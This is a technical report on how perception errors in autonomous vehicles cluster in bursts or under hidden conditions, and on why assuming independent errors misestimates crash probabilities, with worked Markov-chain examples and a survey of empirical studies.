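# Correlated and state-dependent perception errors in closed-loop safety analysis

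## How perception errors enter a control loop

Many autonomous machines, including automated cars, drones and experimental systems for taxiing aircraft, depend on neural networks to extract information from camera images or laser scans. A safety analysis has to estimate how often these networks' errors lead to accidents, which depends on when the errors occur as well as how many there are. A car that fails to detect an obstacle in one frame out of twenty may be safe if the failures are spread out, but may crash if the same number occur within one second. This report covers perception errors that occur in runs or cluster in particular conditions, and methods for calculating the risk they create.

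### The loop

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four parts. A sensor, such as a camera or a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances), produces a reading of the current situation. A perception network turns the reading into an estimate, such as "vehicle ahead". A controller turns the estimate into a command, such as "brake". The dynamics, meaning the physics of the vehicle, turn the command into a new situation, which the sensor reads at the next step. Because the output of the last part feeds the first, the system is a closed loop.

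In symbols close to those of Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, one pass through the loop is

$$o_t = g(s_t, e_t), \qquad y_t = h(o_t), \qquad u_t = c(y_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ (for a car, its speed and its distance to the obstacle), and $e_t$ is everything else that affects the image, such as light, weather and the colour of the obstacle. The sensor $g$ produces the reading $o_t$, the network $h$ produces the output $y_t$, the controller $c$ produces the command $u_t$, and the dynamics $f$ produce the next state.

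The network $h$ is a fixed function, so the same image always gives the same output. The probability of a perception error therefore comes from $e_t$, because many different images are compatible with the same distance and speed, and the network handles only some of them correctly. A wrong $y_t$ also changes the command, which changes the next state and, in turn, the next image. Tests on recorded images lack this feedback because the recorded car follows the same path whatever the network outputs.

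### A car that brakes for a stopped vehicle

The running example is a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Its camera delivers 10 frames a second, and the network misses the stopped vehicle in 5% of frames on average. The car brakes only when the network detects the vehicle. If the network misses it in five frames in a row at the critical distance, the car hits it.

These numbers are close to those in *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), which builds a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a LiDAR object detector on a car limited to 40 km/h. That detector also ran at 10 frames a second, and it missed the car ahead in 5.2% of uncrowded test scenes. The car normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and stops 4 m short of the obstacle, but it can brake at 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. When detection fails, the car at worst speeds up again, at 3.02 m/s². Using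 physics and simulation, the paper finds that the shortest interruption of braking that leads to a crash lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 m from the stopped car.

At 19.65 m, gentle braking has slowed the car from 11.1 m/s to about 7.9 m/s. After four missed frames it is travelling at 9.1 m/s with 16.2 m left, and an emergency stop takes 14.6 m. After five it is travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.3 m left and needs 15.6 m to stop.

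The running example leaves out that car's tracker, software that keeps an object in memory for a while after detections stop. Salay and colleagues' tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash takes 14 missed frames instead of five. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reuses the same scenario and counts. Without a tracker, the controller responds to each frame separately. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses an emergency-braking controller of this type. The controller does not brake if the network misses the obstacle, and otherwise chooses between no, light and full braking based on the time to collision and the braking distance. A tracker would relax the five-frame limit but introduce other errors.

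### Kinds of perception error

A perception error is a difference between what the perception system outputs and what is true. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish four:

- a miss (false negative), where a real object is absent from the output;
- a false detection (false positive), where the output contains an object that does not exist;
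- a wrong class, for example a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian;
- a wrong parameter, such as position, size or speed.

These errors affect the braking car differently. If the system misses an object, the car has no reason to brake. A false detection, which *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) also calls a "ghost" target, makes the car brake unnecessarily. A wrong class may do no harm if the car would stop for either object. A wrong position shifts the point at which the car starts to brake, and the error's pattern over time matters as much as its size. In the simulations of *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026), a controller partly smoothed out an error that flipped direction rapidly, whereas a lasting offset kept pushing the vehicle off its path. Many systems calculate speed by following one object across frames. If the software fails to match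 the object from one frame to the next, the speed estimate becomes less accurate even when every detection is correct.

For the braking car, it takes a sequence of errors to cause the collision, so Salay and colleagues define a misperception for one frame and then a "misperception pattern", a set of drives in which misperceptions occur in some specified arrangement. The safety requirement concerns the pattern, but the network processes one frame at a time and developers test it that way. Any analysis therefore needs a rule for deriving the pattern's probability from the single-frame error rate.

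### Independence, bursts and Markov chains

The simplest rule is independence. Write $m_t = 1$ if the network misses the vehicle in frame $t$, and $m_t = 0$ if it does not. Errors are independent if the probability of an error in one frame stays the same whatever happens in the others. The probability of any sequence is then the product of the single-frame probabilities:

$$P(m_1, \dots, m_n) = P(m_1)\,P(m_2) \cdots P(m_n).$$

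A weaker assumption lets the miss rate vary with the state. Errors are conditionally independent if, once an analyst knows the system's state, earlier errors carry no further information about the current frame:

$$P(m_t = 1 \mid s_0, \dots, s_t,\; m_0, \dots, m_{t-1}) = p(s_t).$$

The condition covers states only up to step $t$ because the next state would reveal the error. If a car has not slowed down between two frames, it evidently did not brake.

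Errors can be independent given some condition and still be strongly correlated when that condition is unknown. Suppose the sun blinds the camera on one approach in ten. On those approaches the network misses the vehicle in half of all frames, independently from frame to frame, and on all other approaches it never misses. The average miss rate is 5%. However, an observer who does not know whether the sun is blinding the camera can infer from a single miss that it is, so the probability of a miss in the next frame rises from 5% to 50%. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) uses the same construction for errors about several features of a scene at one moment. Those errors are independent only given whether a hidden event has happened.

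A burst is a run of consecutive frames in which perception fails, and its length is the number of frames. In the running example, a burst of five frames at the critical distance causes a collision.

The standard tool for describing bursts is a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends on the past only through its present state. The formal definition in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) consists mainly of a countable set of states, a starting distribution over them, and a transition probability for every pair of states. For each state, the probabilities of leaving or staying add up to one.

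A Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", is enough for the braking car. Let $a$ be the probability that a miss follows a detection, and $b$ the probability that a detection follows a miss. Over a long run the chain enters the missed state as often as it leaves it, so the share of missed frames is $a/(a+b)$. A burst of misses ends with probability $b$ at each frame, so its average length is $1/b$ frames.

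With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.95$, the chain produces independent errors, because the probability of a miss is 5% after either a detection or a miss. The average burst of misses lasts 1.05 frames. With $a \approx 0.013$ and $b = 0.25$, the average burst lasts four frames, or 0.4 seconds, but the network still misses 5% of frames, so a test that counts only missed frames cannot distinguish the two networks.

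Piazzoni and colleagues generate misses in their driving simulator with a two-state Markov chain. They set the long-run probability of a miss and the "mean sojourn time", the average time the chain spends in a state before it changes, which they vary up to ten seconds. One limitation of the two-state chain is that a burst of misses that has lasted thirty frames is as likely to end at the next frame as one that has just begun. This suits a flickering detection better than a vehicle that the network cannot recognise at all.

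### Why errors cluster

Three different mechanisms produce runs of errors, and they call for different models.

Successive frames show nearly the same scene. At 7.9 m/s and 10 frames a second, the car moves less than 0.8 m between frames, so from 20 m away the image of the stopped vehicle grows by only about 4%. The network is a fixed function, and nearly identical inputs usually give the same output, although a small change can sometimes alter a borderline detection. *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking* (2020) accounts for this similarity when it combines laser scans of one object. It counts two scans as independent observations only if they differ by more than a set threshold, and it does not run the classifier again until a sufficiently different scan arrives. Knowing the distance and lighting exactly does not remove the dependence between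 frames, because neighbouring frames also share the viewing angle, the background and many small details that no model includes.

The error rate may also depend on a state that the model tracks, most clearly distance. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that a distant object covers fewer pixels in a camera image and returns fewer laser points, and that some areas around a car have fewer sensors covering them. An approaching car spends many consecutive frames far from the obstacle, where misses are common, and then many close to it, where they are rarer, so misses cluster early in the approach. Because the model already contains the distance, an analyst can account for this directly, as Cleaveland and colleagues do by estimating a separate detection probability for each band of distance. If distance were the only cause of clustering, errors would be conditionally independent given the state.

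Glare or an unusually dark vehicle is a harder problem because the condition persists and raises the error rate, but the model does not track it. Salay and colleagues use the term "perception-only conditions" for circumstances that make misperceptions more likely without constraining how the vehicle drives, and they show that these conditions differ in how errors follow one another. They regard each error in the position estimates caused by rain as independent of the next, whereas the problem recurs in every frame when the other car's surface reflects badly. Their own calculation assumes independent misses. They consider this appropriate for "typical" cars, but for an unusual car they expect that one miss probably means that all later frames will be misses too.

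Whether a condition is tracked or hidden depends on the model. Glare is no longer hidden once the analyst adds a variable for it and can measure it. Watson and colleagues do this with bright and dark lighting, each of which lasts for a stated number of steps in their model. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) relies on domain experts to name the most important environmental factors. Any factor they leave out stays hidden and continues to cause errors.

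The analysis depends on how $e_t$ is modeled in the loop equations. Peper and colleagues draw a value of $e_t$ from a probability distribution at each step. If the draws are independent given the state, a vehicle could be black in one frame and white in the next. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) instead holds one environmental value fixed for a whole run, so a dark vehicle stays dark. In reality, sensor noise changes with every frame, glare may last until the next bend, and the paint on the stopped vehicle does not change. Independent noise is still convenient in experiments. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), a study of robots that learn from demonstrations, adds independent noise at each step in most of its tests. It lists this as a limitation because real errors depend on viewpoint, occlusion and the pose of the object.

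### Why analysts use a per-step error probability

Despite these problems, many analyses start from a single error probability for each step, because it makes the calculation possible. Nobody can fully describe a camera, a street and a network with millions of parameters in mathematical terms and then check every case. Watson and colleagues replace the sensor and the network with a table $\alpha$, which gives the probability of each possible output in each state. They fill it in by running the network on labelled data and counting the outputs. Badithela and colleagues take their probabilities from the confusion matrix, which developers already produce to record how often the network assigns each label to objects of each true class. For the braking car, the table needs one row for each band of distance and two columns, "detected" and "missed", however large the network is. Combined with the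 controller and the dynamics, it yields a Markov chain in which the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the sum of $\alpha(s)(y)$ over all outputs $y$ that make the car move from $s$ to $s'$. A probabilistic model checker, a program such as PRISM or Storm that computes the probability that a chain violates a stated property, can then calculate the risk of a collision. Badithela and colleagues note that these tools have handled chains with billions of states. The calculation multiplies per-step probabilities along each path, which is correct only if errors are conditionally independent given the states in the model. Counting the images one at a time also discards the order in which the errors occurred, and therefore the length of every burst.

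## How long perception failures last in practice

To measure bursts of perception failures, researchers need recordings in which an object stays in view for many frames and its position in each frame is reliably known. Few researchers have published burst lengths. One study gives a distribution from a simulator. Others describe flickering detections, single long failures, or models of persistence without the underlying numbers.

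### Measures of persistence

The most direct measure is the distribution of burst lengths, meaning the share of bursts that last one frame, two frames and so on. If failures follow the two-state Markov chain, in which a burst ends with probability $b$ at each frame, the length $L$ has a geometric distribution:

$$P(L = k) = (1-b)^{k-1}\,b, \qquad P(L \ge k) = (1-b)^{k-1}.$$

With $b = 0.25$, 32% of bursts last at least the five frames that cause a collision in the running example, compared with about six in a million in the independent case, $b = 0.95$. The average burst length can be short even when some bursts are long enough to cause a collision. For example, a recording with nine one-frame bursts and one eleven-frame burst has an average burst length of two frames, but 11 of its 20 missed frames belong to the long burst.

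A simpler measure is the probability of a miss given a miss in the previous frame, estimated as the share of misses that are followed by another miss. If errors are independent, this equals the overall miss rate, which is 5% in the running example. For the chain with $b = 0.25$, it is 75%. Because the measure covers only one step, it does not show whether a burst that has already lasted two seconds is likely to continue.

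Position errors need a different measure, because they vary in size as well as duration. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the difference between the reported and the true position at step $t$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The autocorrelation at a lag of $k$ frames is

$$\rho_k = \frac{E\big[(\varepsilon_t - \mu)(\varepsilon_{t+k} - \mu)\big]}{\sigma^2}.$$

White noise has $\rho_k = 0$ at every lag $k \geq 1$. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9 and the correlation decays geometrically, it is still 0.35 after ten frames, so an error of one metre is on average still about 35 cm one second later. The measured autocorrelation also depends on which mean is subtracted. If a detector places a lorry one metre too close in every frame, plus random noise, an analyst who subtracts that lorry's own average error will find almost no autocorrelation, although the offset never goes away.

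Burst lengths also depend on how a study defines a miss. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) covers choices testers must make before counting errors. One is whether to count a single missed frame in the middle of a long track, which may be irrelevant to the driving task. If testers don't count it, every one-frame burst disappears from the statistics. Another is how to treat computing time. If testers timestamp each output with the time of the sensor reading, the delay before the car learns about a new object does not show up as a miss. Salvi and colleagues treat a miss as hazardous only if the object lies within a region of interest, which removes many bursts involving cars elsewhere on the road.

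Frame rates also differ. nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving recordings of 20 seconds each, is annotated with the true objects only twice a second. The shortest dangerous interruption in Salay and colleagues' safety case, 0.48 seconds, can fit between two annotated frames. The same transition probability also gives different burst durations at different frame rates. If a miss has a 75% chance of being followed by another miss, the average burst lasts two seconds at 2 Hz but only 0.4 seconds at 10 Hz.

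### Short bursts and flicker

*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) provides the only available distribution of how long misses last. It used ten minutes of simulated driving with a 15 Hz camera and found that the runs of frames in which YOLOv3, a widely used detector, missed a vehicle or pedestrian followed an exponential distribution. This is the continuous counterpart of the geometric distribution that a two-state chain produces, so the result gives the chain some support, though it is limited. The drive yielded only about 9,000 frames, in which a rare condition that disrupts detection throughout an approach would hardly appear. The study also counted an object as missed if the predicted box overlapped the true one by less than 60%, so some of these runs consist of loosely placed boxes rather than undetected objects.

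Other work from the same period also suggests that failures are short. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, ran three detectors on 8,140 frames from 73 everyday videos and looked for momentary misses, in which the detector's confidence drops in one frame and is high again in the next. They found 264 to 367 such frames per detector, or 3.2% to 4.5% of the total. They inspected the cases visually and attributed 61% to 72% of them to visible causes such as motion blur, occlusion or a cluttered background.

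Most of the rest came from the detectors' design. These networks score a fixed grid of default boxes, called anchors, and adjust the best one to fit the object. As an object moves or grows in the image, the best anchor changes. Hosoya and colleagues enlarged and shrank the affected frames in steps of 2% and found that confidence dipped at the size where the best anchor changed. A softer rule for choosing training examples cut these misses from 61–75 per detector to 11–19.

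The study's definition requires a confident detection immediately before and after the miss. It therefore excludes every burst of two frames or more, and the study cannot show that long bursts are rare. The definition also includes some frames in which the object was not lost, because a confidence that falls from 0.65 to 0.55 meets it but stays above the usual threshold of 0.5. The anchor mechanism might cause longer failures on the road. In the running example, the image of a stopped vehicle 20 m ahead grows by about 4% per frame, so it would pass through a dip quickly, but a vehicle that the car follows at a constant distance could remain in one.

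Detections can flicker even when the scene hardly changes. *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018) ran the YOLO detector on images that fixed cameras had taken one second apart. In a New York alley, two cars stood in view for about 20 seconds, but YOLO occasionally reported only one. At a café, one person was in view for 12 seconds, but YOLO's count varied between zero, one and two people. These are counts per image, so they do not show how long YOLO missed any particular person or car.

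*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) uses flicker to find misses in unlabeled recordings. The method flags a suspected miss when a tracker predicts an object in the current frame but the detector does not report it, or when the detector finds an object in only one of the two images from a stereo camera, a pair of cameras mounted side by side. A classifier then removes false alarms. On KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, the tracker comparison found 1,335 misses by one detector and the stereo comparison found 1,509, but only 493 were in both sets. Many misses therefore disappear when the viewpoint shifts by the distance between two cameras on the same car. The detector was trained only on computer-game images, which probably raised its error rate on real roads.

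### Failures that last for seconds

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two much longer failures in public driving data. In a nuScenes recording, the tracker AB3DMOT reported a non-existent object 20 to 25 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds, or 39 annotated frames. The recordings last only 20 seconds, so the phantom may well have continued after this one ended. In Argoverse 2, which has ten annotated frames per second, the detector BEVFusion produced no detection matching a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds.

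The paper measures the effect of a false detection by multiplying its duration by the average braking needed to respond to it. The 19-second phantom never required braking above 1.6 m/s², but over its full duration this added up to a speed loss of 7.2 m/s, about 26 km/h. For a miss, the paper uses the hardest braking needed at any moment. For the undetected vehicle this was 2.4 m/s², early in the episode while the gap was closing. The braking needed fell to zero once both vehicles had stopped, so most of the 16-second miss was harmless.

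Both cases come from recordings in which BEVFusion, the tested perception system, did not control the car. The car slowed behind the undetected vehicle anyway, and the scene then barely changed, which makes a long burst of errors more likely. If BEVFusion had controlled the brakes, the car would have kept closing the gap, which would have changed its view of the vehicle and increased the braking required. Kaul and colleagues chose the two cases to illustrate their measures, so the cases are weak evidence of how often such failures occur. In their evaluation, between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

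Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, came closest to measuring persistence across a whole dataset. They replayed the nuScenes recordings through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and noted whether Apollo detected each real object in each annotated frame. They grouped these results by 30-degree sector and 10 m-wide ring around the car, and by four levels of visibility (how much of the object the car could see). For each combination they estimated a separate two-state chain by counting how often each state, detected or missed, followed itself or the other. Where there was little data, they pulled the estimates towards those of neighbouring zones.

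This procedure yields the probability of a miss after a miss for every zone and level of visibility, but the paper reports only the detection rates, which are compatible with any average burst length. The matching rule was also lenient enough that an output up to 10 m from the true object could count as a detection, which shortens bursts. An error of that size would itself be dangerous at 20 m from a stopped vehicle.

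Studies from 2026 still tend to publish comparisons without durations. *Following the Flow* (2026) concerns the detection of small objects with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images. It reports the longest interruption in the detection of each target, but divides this by the time the target was present so that long and short appearances are comparable. A value of 0.1 could therefore mean three frames or thirty. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the internal activity of a LiDAR detector to warn of missed objects. On nuScenes, a version that used several frames separated failures from successes better than an otherwise identical single-frame version. The earlier frames therefore carry information about misses, which is evidence against independence but does not show how long bursts of misses last.

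### Position errors over time

Researchers have modelled the persistence of position errors more often than they have published measurements of it. According to the review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), these models usually predict the error at each time step from the previous error and the object's current state. One model in the review, for the distance to an object, used KITTI recordings from highways and urban areas. Others used a company's own recordings. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that most published error models rely on private data, so they cannot be compared directly.

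An analyst also needs to know the true positions of other road users independently of the car's sensors. In 2020, Krajewski and colleagues obtained these positions by filming traffic from drones, then compared them with the output of a LiDAR-based system on the car. An overhead view avoids most of the occlusions that affect the car, so it can provide true positions when the car's perception is poor.

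The model in *PEM* is simpler for position errors than for misses. Each zone has an average offset, which lasts as long as the object remains in the zone, and a random part, which is white noise drawn afresh in every frame. In one of the paper's experiments, which simulated 500 encounters with a pedestrian stepping into the road, a camera-only system could not drive safely, although it detected the pedestrian about as often as the systems with LiDAR did. Piazzoni and colleagues attribute this to large position errors, which kept the car from recognising that it was about to hit the pedestrian.

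### Failures under particular conditions

Whether a failure lasts as long as the condition behind it differs from one condition to another, and the evidence is uneven.

Occlusion has the clearest effect. In the nuScenes study, Apollo detected objects more often when more of the object was visible, with every combination of sensors and in almost every direction. If a parked lorry hides a pedestrian completely, no camera or LiDAR on the car can detect the pedestrian, so the failure lasts as long as the occlusion. A partial occlusion only raises the miss rate. Very brief occlusions are among the causes of the single-frame misses that Hosoya and colleagues report.

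Distance has a more gradual effect. Detection rates fell as objects got further away, and in the area straight ahead they fell faster for LiDAR than for the camera. Adding the camera to the LiDAR helped beyond 30 m, but the combined system detected distant objects less often than the camera did alone. A car travelling at 7.9 m/s crosses a 10 m ring in about 1.3 seconds, or 13 frames at 10 Hz, and its miss rate changes as it crosses. A car following another at a steady distance stays in one ring throughout. Whether misses within a ring come singly or in runs depends on the transition probabilities, which the paper leaves out.

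The evidence on colour does not fully support Salay and colleagues' expectation that a detector which misses an unusual car once will keep missing it. Dark surfaces return less laser light, but *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows a distant black car in KITTI that a LiDAR detector lost for three frames and then found again. The car's colour had not changed, so colour alone did not determine whether the detector found it. The colour probably made the car hard enough to detect that small changes in the view decided the result. This is a single example, and a car that the detector missed throughout would fit the expectation.

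The evidence on object pose is only indirect. When a car turns, its outline in the image becomes wider or narrower. Hosoya and colleagues tested whether such changes in proportion caused momentary misses, as changes in size did, and found no cases where they did. They suggest that objects in their videos changed proportion less often than they moved or grew. A car seen from an unfamiliar angle would normally keep that angle for many frames, so a failure that depends on pose could last just as long.

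Low sun is the most obvious case for a persistent error model, but the available comparison does not settle whether one is needed. Ramanagopal and colleagues applied their method to recordings from Oxford, with about the same number of images from sunny and overcast days. For one detector, they found 5,798 suspected misses in the sunny images and 6,272 in the overcast ones. However, most driving on a sunny day does not face a low sun. The method also relies on the detector finding the object at some moment or in one of the two cameras, so it leaves out the longest failures, such as when glare hides a car from both cameras during the whole approach.

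The *PEM* model does not cover rain, fog or darkness because it can only reproduce conditions that its data include and label. *PEM* lists weather as future work. Published burst lengths for these conditions are scarce, so analysts tend to assume a duration, as Watson and colleagues do for the bright and dark spells in their taxiing model.

Failures also cluster by place. Ramanagopal and colleagues mapped the suspected misses from Oxford and found that several intersections had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar. The cause could be the layout, the background or the direction of the light. A car that passes the same intersection every day would meet the same difficulty each time, so its failures there would be correlated between journeys as well as between frames.

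### How trackers shorten and lengthen bursts

Most driving systems pass detections through a tracker, which can completely hide short bursts of missed detections. In Salay and colleagues' safety case, the tracker drops an object only at the ninth consecutive miss, so if the detector missed a vehicle eight times in a row during an approach, a test of the tracker's output would show no failure.

Some methods that fill gaps in detection work only in hindsight. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) describes a tracker that follows an object after the detector has lost it. If the detector finds the object again, the software adds the tracker's boxes to the earlier frames where the object was missed. This improves the analysis of recorded video, but a braking car needs the missing boxes during the gap, before the detector has recovered. Burst lengths measured after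 such processing would therefore be far too short for a safety analysis.

Other methods work while the vehicle is moving. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (El Shair and Rawashdeh, 2022) adds an event camera to a system with an ordinary camera. When the detector misses a vehicle that the system was already tracking, the system searches the event data for a matching pattern near the vehicle's last known position. This search and more precise bounding boxes together raised a combined score for detection and tracking from 56.6% to 64.9% at 24 frames per second. The gain shows that many of the missed detections were recoverable. There may be less to gain with a strong detector. In Motro and Ghosh's tests, a tracker that allowed for persistent misses improved tracking accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.6%.

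A tracker can only hold an object that the detector has already found. Ramanagopal and colleagues give the example of a car pulling out of a driveway. If the detector misses the car for the first ten frames, a collision may happen before tracking can begin. Trackers can also prolong errors. They need time to drop an object that has really disappeared, and a tracker that accepts a false detection may keep tracking it, as with the 19-second phantom.

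### Evidence from accidents

Piazzoni and colleagues cite the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal 2018 collision between an automated test vehicle and a pedestrian as a case where the vehicle did not adequately handle a perception error. Such an accident shows that a failure can last long enough to matter on a public road, but it doesn't show how many equally long failures ended harmlessly because the road was empty or the driver took over. A risk estimate needs counts of both the harmful and the harmless failures, which recordings from whole fleets could supply. Ramanagopal and colleagues designed their method for this purpose, since it needs no human labels, but it would still miss every object that the fleet's detectors never found.

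## What assuming independent errors does to the failure probability

Salay and colleagues use the term "linking expression" for a rule that turns single-frame error probabilities into a bound on the probability of a hazardous sequence. Their safety case allows a different linking expression for each perception-only condition, such as rain or an unusual car surface. Multiplying the single-frame miss rates is the simplest linking expression, and it is correct only if the errors are independent.

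### Five misses in a row

In the running example, the car crashes if the network misses the stopped vehicle in all five frames at the critical distance. If misses are independent, the probability is

$$0.05^5 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about 3.1 in 10 million approaches.

Now suppose the network still misses 5% of frames on average, but a miss follows a miss with 80% probability. In the two-state Markov chain, this means $b = 0.2$ and an average burst of half a second. The 5% average then requires $a$, the probability of a miss after a detection, to be about 0.0105. The first of the five frames is a miss with probability 5%, and each of the other four follows a miss, so the probability of a crash is

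$$0.05 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.0205.$$

This is about 2% of approaches, 65,536 times the independent figure. The first frame contributes the same 5% in both calculations, but each of the other four is 16 times as likely to be a miss, and $16^4 = 65{,}536$.

If the miss rate is $p$ and a miss follows a miss with probability $c$, then $k$ consecutive misses are $(c/p)^{k-1}$ times as likely as under independence. Even weak clustering therefore has a large effect. With a 5% miss rate, five misses in a row are 16 times as likely as under independence if $c$ is 10%, and 10,000 times as likely if $c$ is 50%. The miss rate alone gives only an upper limit of 5% on the probability of five misses in a row, because they cannot happen more often than a miss in the first frame.

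The error from assuming independence grows with the number of consecutive misses that a system can tolerate. With Salay and colleagues' tracker, a crash takes 14 consecutive missed frames instead of five. If misses were independent, the nine extra frames would make a crash about 500 billion times less likely. In the 80% chain, where a miss follows a miss 80% of the time, they reduce its probability from 2% to 0.27%, a factor of about seven.

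So far the calculation has covered five particular frames. Some safety requirements rule out a long burst anywhere in a longer period, such as 30 frames, or three seconds. A run of at least five misses can begin at any frame from 1 to 26. For the chain, it begins at frame 1 with probability 0.0205. To begin at a later frame, it needs a detection just before it, so the probability is $0.95 \times a \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.0041$ for each of the 25 other positions. The expected number of such runs is

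$$0.0205 + 25 \times 0.0041 \approx 0.12,$$

compared with 0.0000077 for independent misses. Two runs of this length seldom fit into 30 frames, so about 12% of 30-frame periods contain one. In the running example, most of these runs would not cause a collision, because they would occur while the car was still far enough away to brake harder afterwards.

### When one error is enough

Assuming independent errors can also overstate the failure probability. Suppose a machine press closes as soon as its camera fails once to detect the operator's hand, and the hand is under the press for 30 frames. The probability of at least one miss is $1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 78.5\%$ if misses are independent, but $1 - 0.95 \times (1-a)^{29} \approx 30\%$ with the chain.

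Both networks miss 1.5 of the 30 frames on average. The independent misses are spread over most of the periods, so a period with any misses contains about two. The chain's misses fall into fewer periods, each with about five.

| Event | Independent misses | Chain with 80% repeats |
|---|---|---|
| All of five given frames missed | 0.000031% | 2.0% |
| Expected runs of five or more in 30 frames | 0.0000077 | 0.12 |
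| At least one miss in 30 frames | 78.5% | 30% |
| At least two misses in 30 frames | 45% | 24% |
| At least three misses in 30 frames | 19% | 20% |

Clustering generally raises the risk from events that need several errors and lowers the risk from events that need only one. When the errors may fall anywhere in the period, the table shows that the chain gives a higher probability than independence only for three or more misses. Two misses in 30 frames are still more likely under independence, because an average period contains 1.5 misses.

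The same car may crash only after a run of misses but brake sharply after a single false detection. If both kinds of error cluster, a calculation that assumes independence understates how often the car crashes and overstates how often it brakes unnecessarily. A developer who used that calculation to set the detector's confidence threshold would tend to set it too high, which reduces false detections but causes more misses.

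### Approaches that differ from one another

Misses can also cluster because some approaches are harder than others. Suppose the network misses the vehicle in 1% of frames on 95% of approaches, and in 81% of frames on the remaining 5%, perhaps because the sun is low. Within each approach, the misses are independent from frame to frame. The average miss rate is again 5%:

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.81 = 0.05.$$

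The probability of five misses in a row is

$$0.95 \times 0.01^5 + 0.05 \times 0.81^5 \approx 0.017,$$

or about 1.7% of approaches, almost all of them difficult ones. This is close to the 2% from the Markov chain.

The difference from the independent result comes from the order of two operations. To get the right answer, the analyst must raise each approach's miss rate to the fifth power and then average the results. Averaging first and then taking the fifth power gives $0.05^5$. If $p$ is the miss rate on a randomly chosen approach, then for any $k \geq 1$

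$$E[p^k] \geq (E[p])^k.$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. It holds because the graph of $p^k$ curves upwards, so a rate above the average raises the mean of $p^k$ more than a rate equally far below lowers it. For $k = 2$, the difference between the two sides is the variance of $p$ between approaches. For $k > 1$, the two sides are equal only if every approach has the same miss rate. Even moderate differences matter. If half of all approaches have a miss rate of 10% and the other half never miss, five misses in a row are 16 times as likely as they would be if every approach had the average rate of 5%.

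By the same reasoning, the effect reverses when one error is enough to cause failure. The probability of at least one miss in $n$ frames is $1 - (1-p)^n$, which is concave in $p$, so differences in $p$ between approaches reduce its average. In the example with 1% and 81%, a miss occurs in about 30% of 30-frame periods, compared with 78.5% under independence.

Averaging too early can also distort a simulation. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) calculates the probability of a simulated run by multiplying the probabilities of each perception output given the state before it. The state can include vehicle positions and speeds or the pixel values of the image. If it includes only positions and speeds, it leaves out the information about glare that pixel values would contain, so the product would be too small for a series of misses caused by the sun.

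### Comparisons in simulation

Samal, Walton and colleagues (2023), in *A Markovian Error Model for False Negatives in DNN-based Perception-Driven Control Systems*, built a Markov model of a neural network's misses and compared it in a drone-control simulator with the usual model, which assumes independent errors. The Markov model gave a better estimate of how well the drone's controller performed.

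Samal and colleagues attribute the effect to a reduced sampling rate, because a controller that receives no detection has no new measurement to act on. In the running example, the two networks deliver the same number of measurements on average, but the gaps between measurements differ. A burst of five misses at 10 frames a second leaves 0.6 seconds between detections, and such a burst follows a detection with probability 0.4% in the Markov chain and about 0.00003% under independence. The simulator comparison covers only one control task, so it supports the Markov model over independent errors but does not show how large the difference would be on a road.

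Piazzoni and colleagues found a similar dependence on detection gaps when they simulated a car following another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose as the detection frequency increased to about 75%, then stayed level. Even with a low detection frequency, the car could avoid a collision if the detection gaps were short enough.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) uses simulation to show roughly how long a gap in detection must last to be dangerous. On a highway, when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking was late and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The threshold is close to the 0.48 seconds in Salay and colleagues' safety case. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a newly detected object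 and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. Consecutive misses can therefore delay braking for longer than the misses themselves last, and a model that counts only the missed frames would understate the risk. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the distance to the vehicle ahead fell below one metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without errors.

### Safety figures calculated from independent errors

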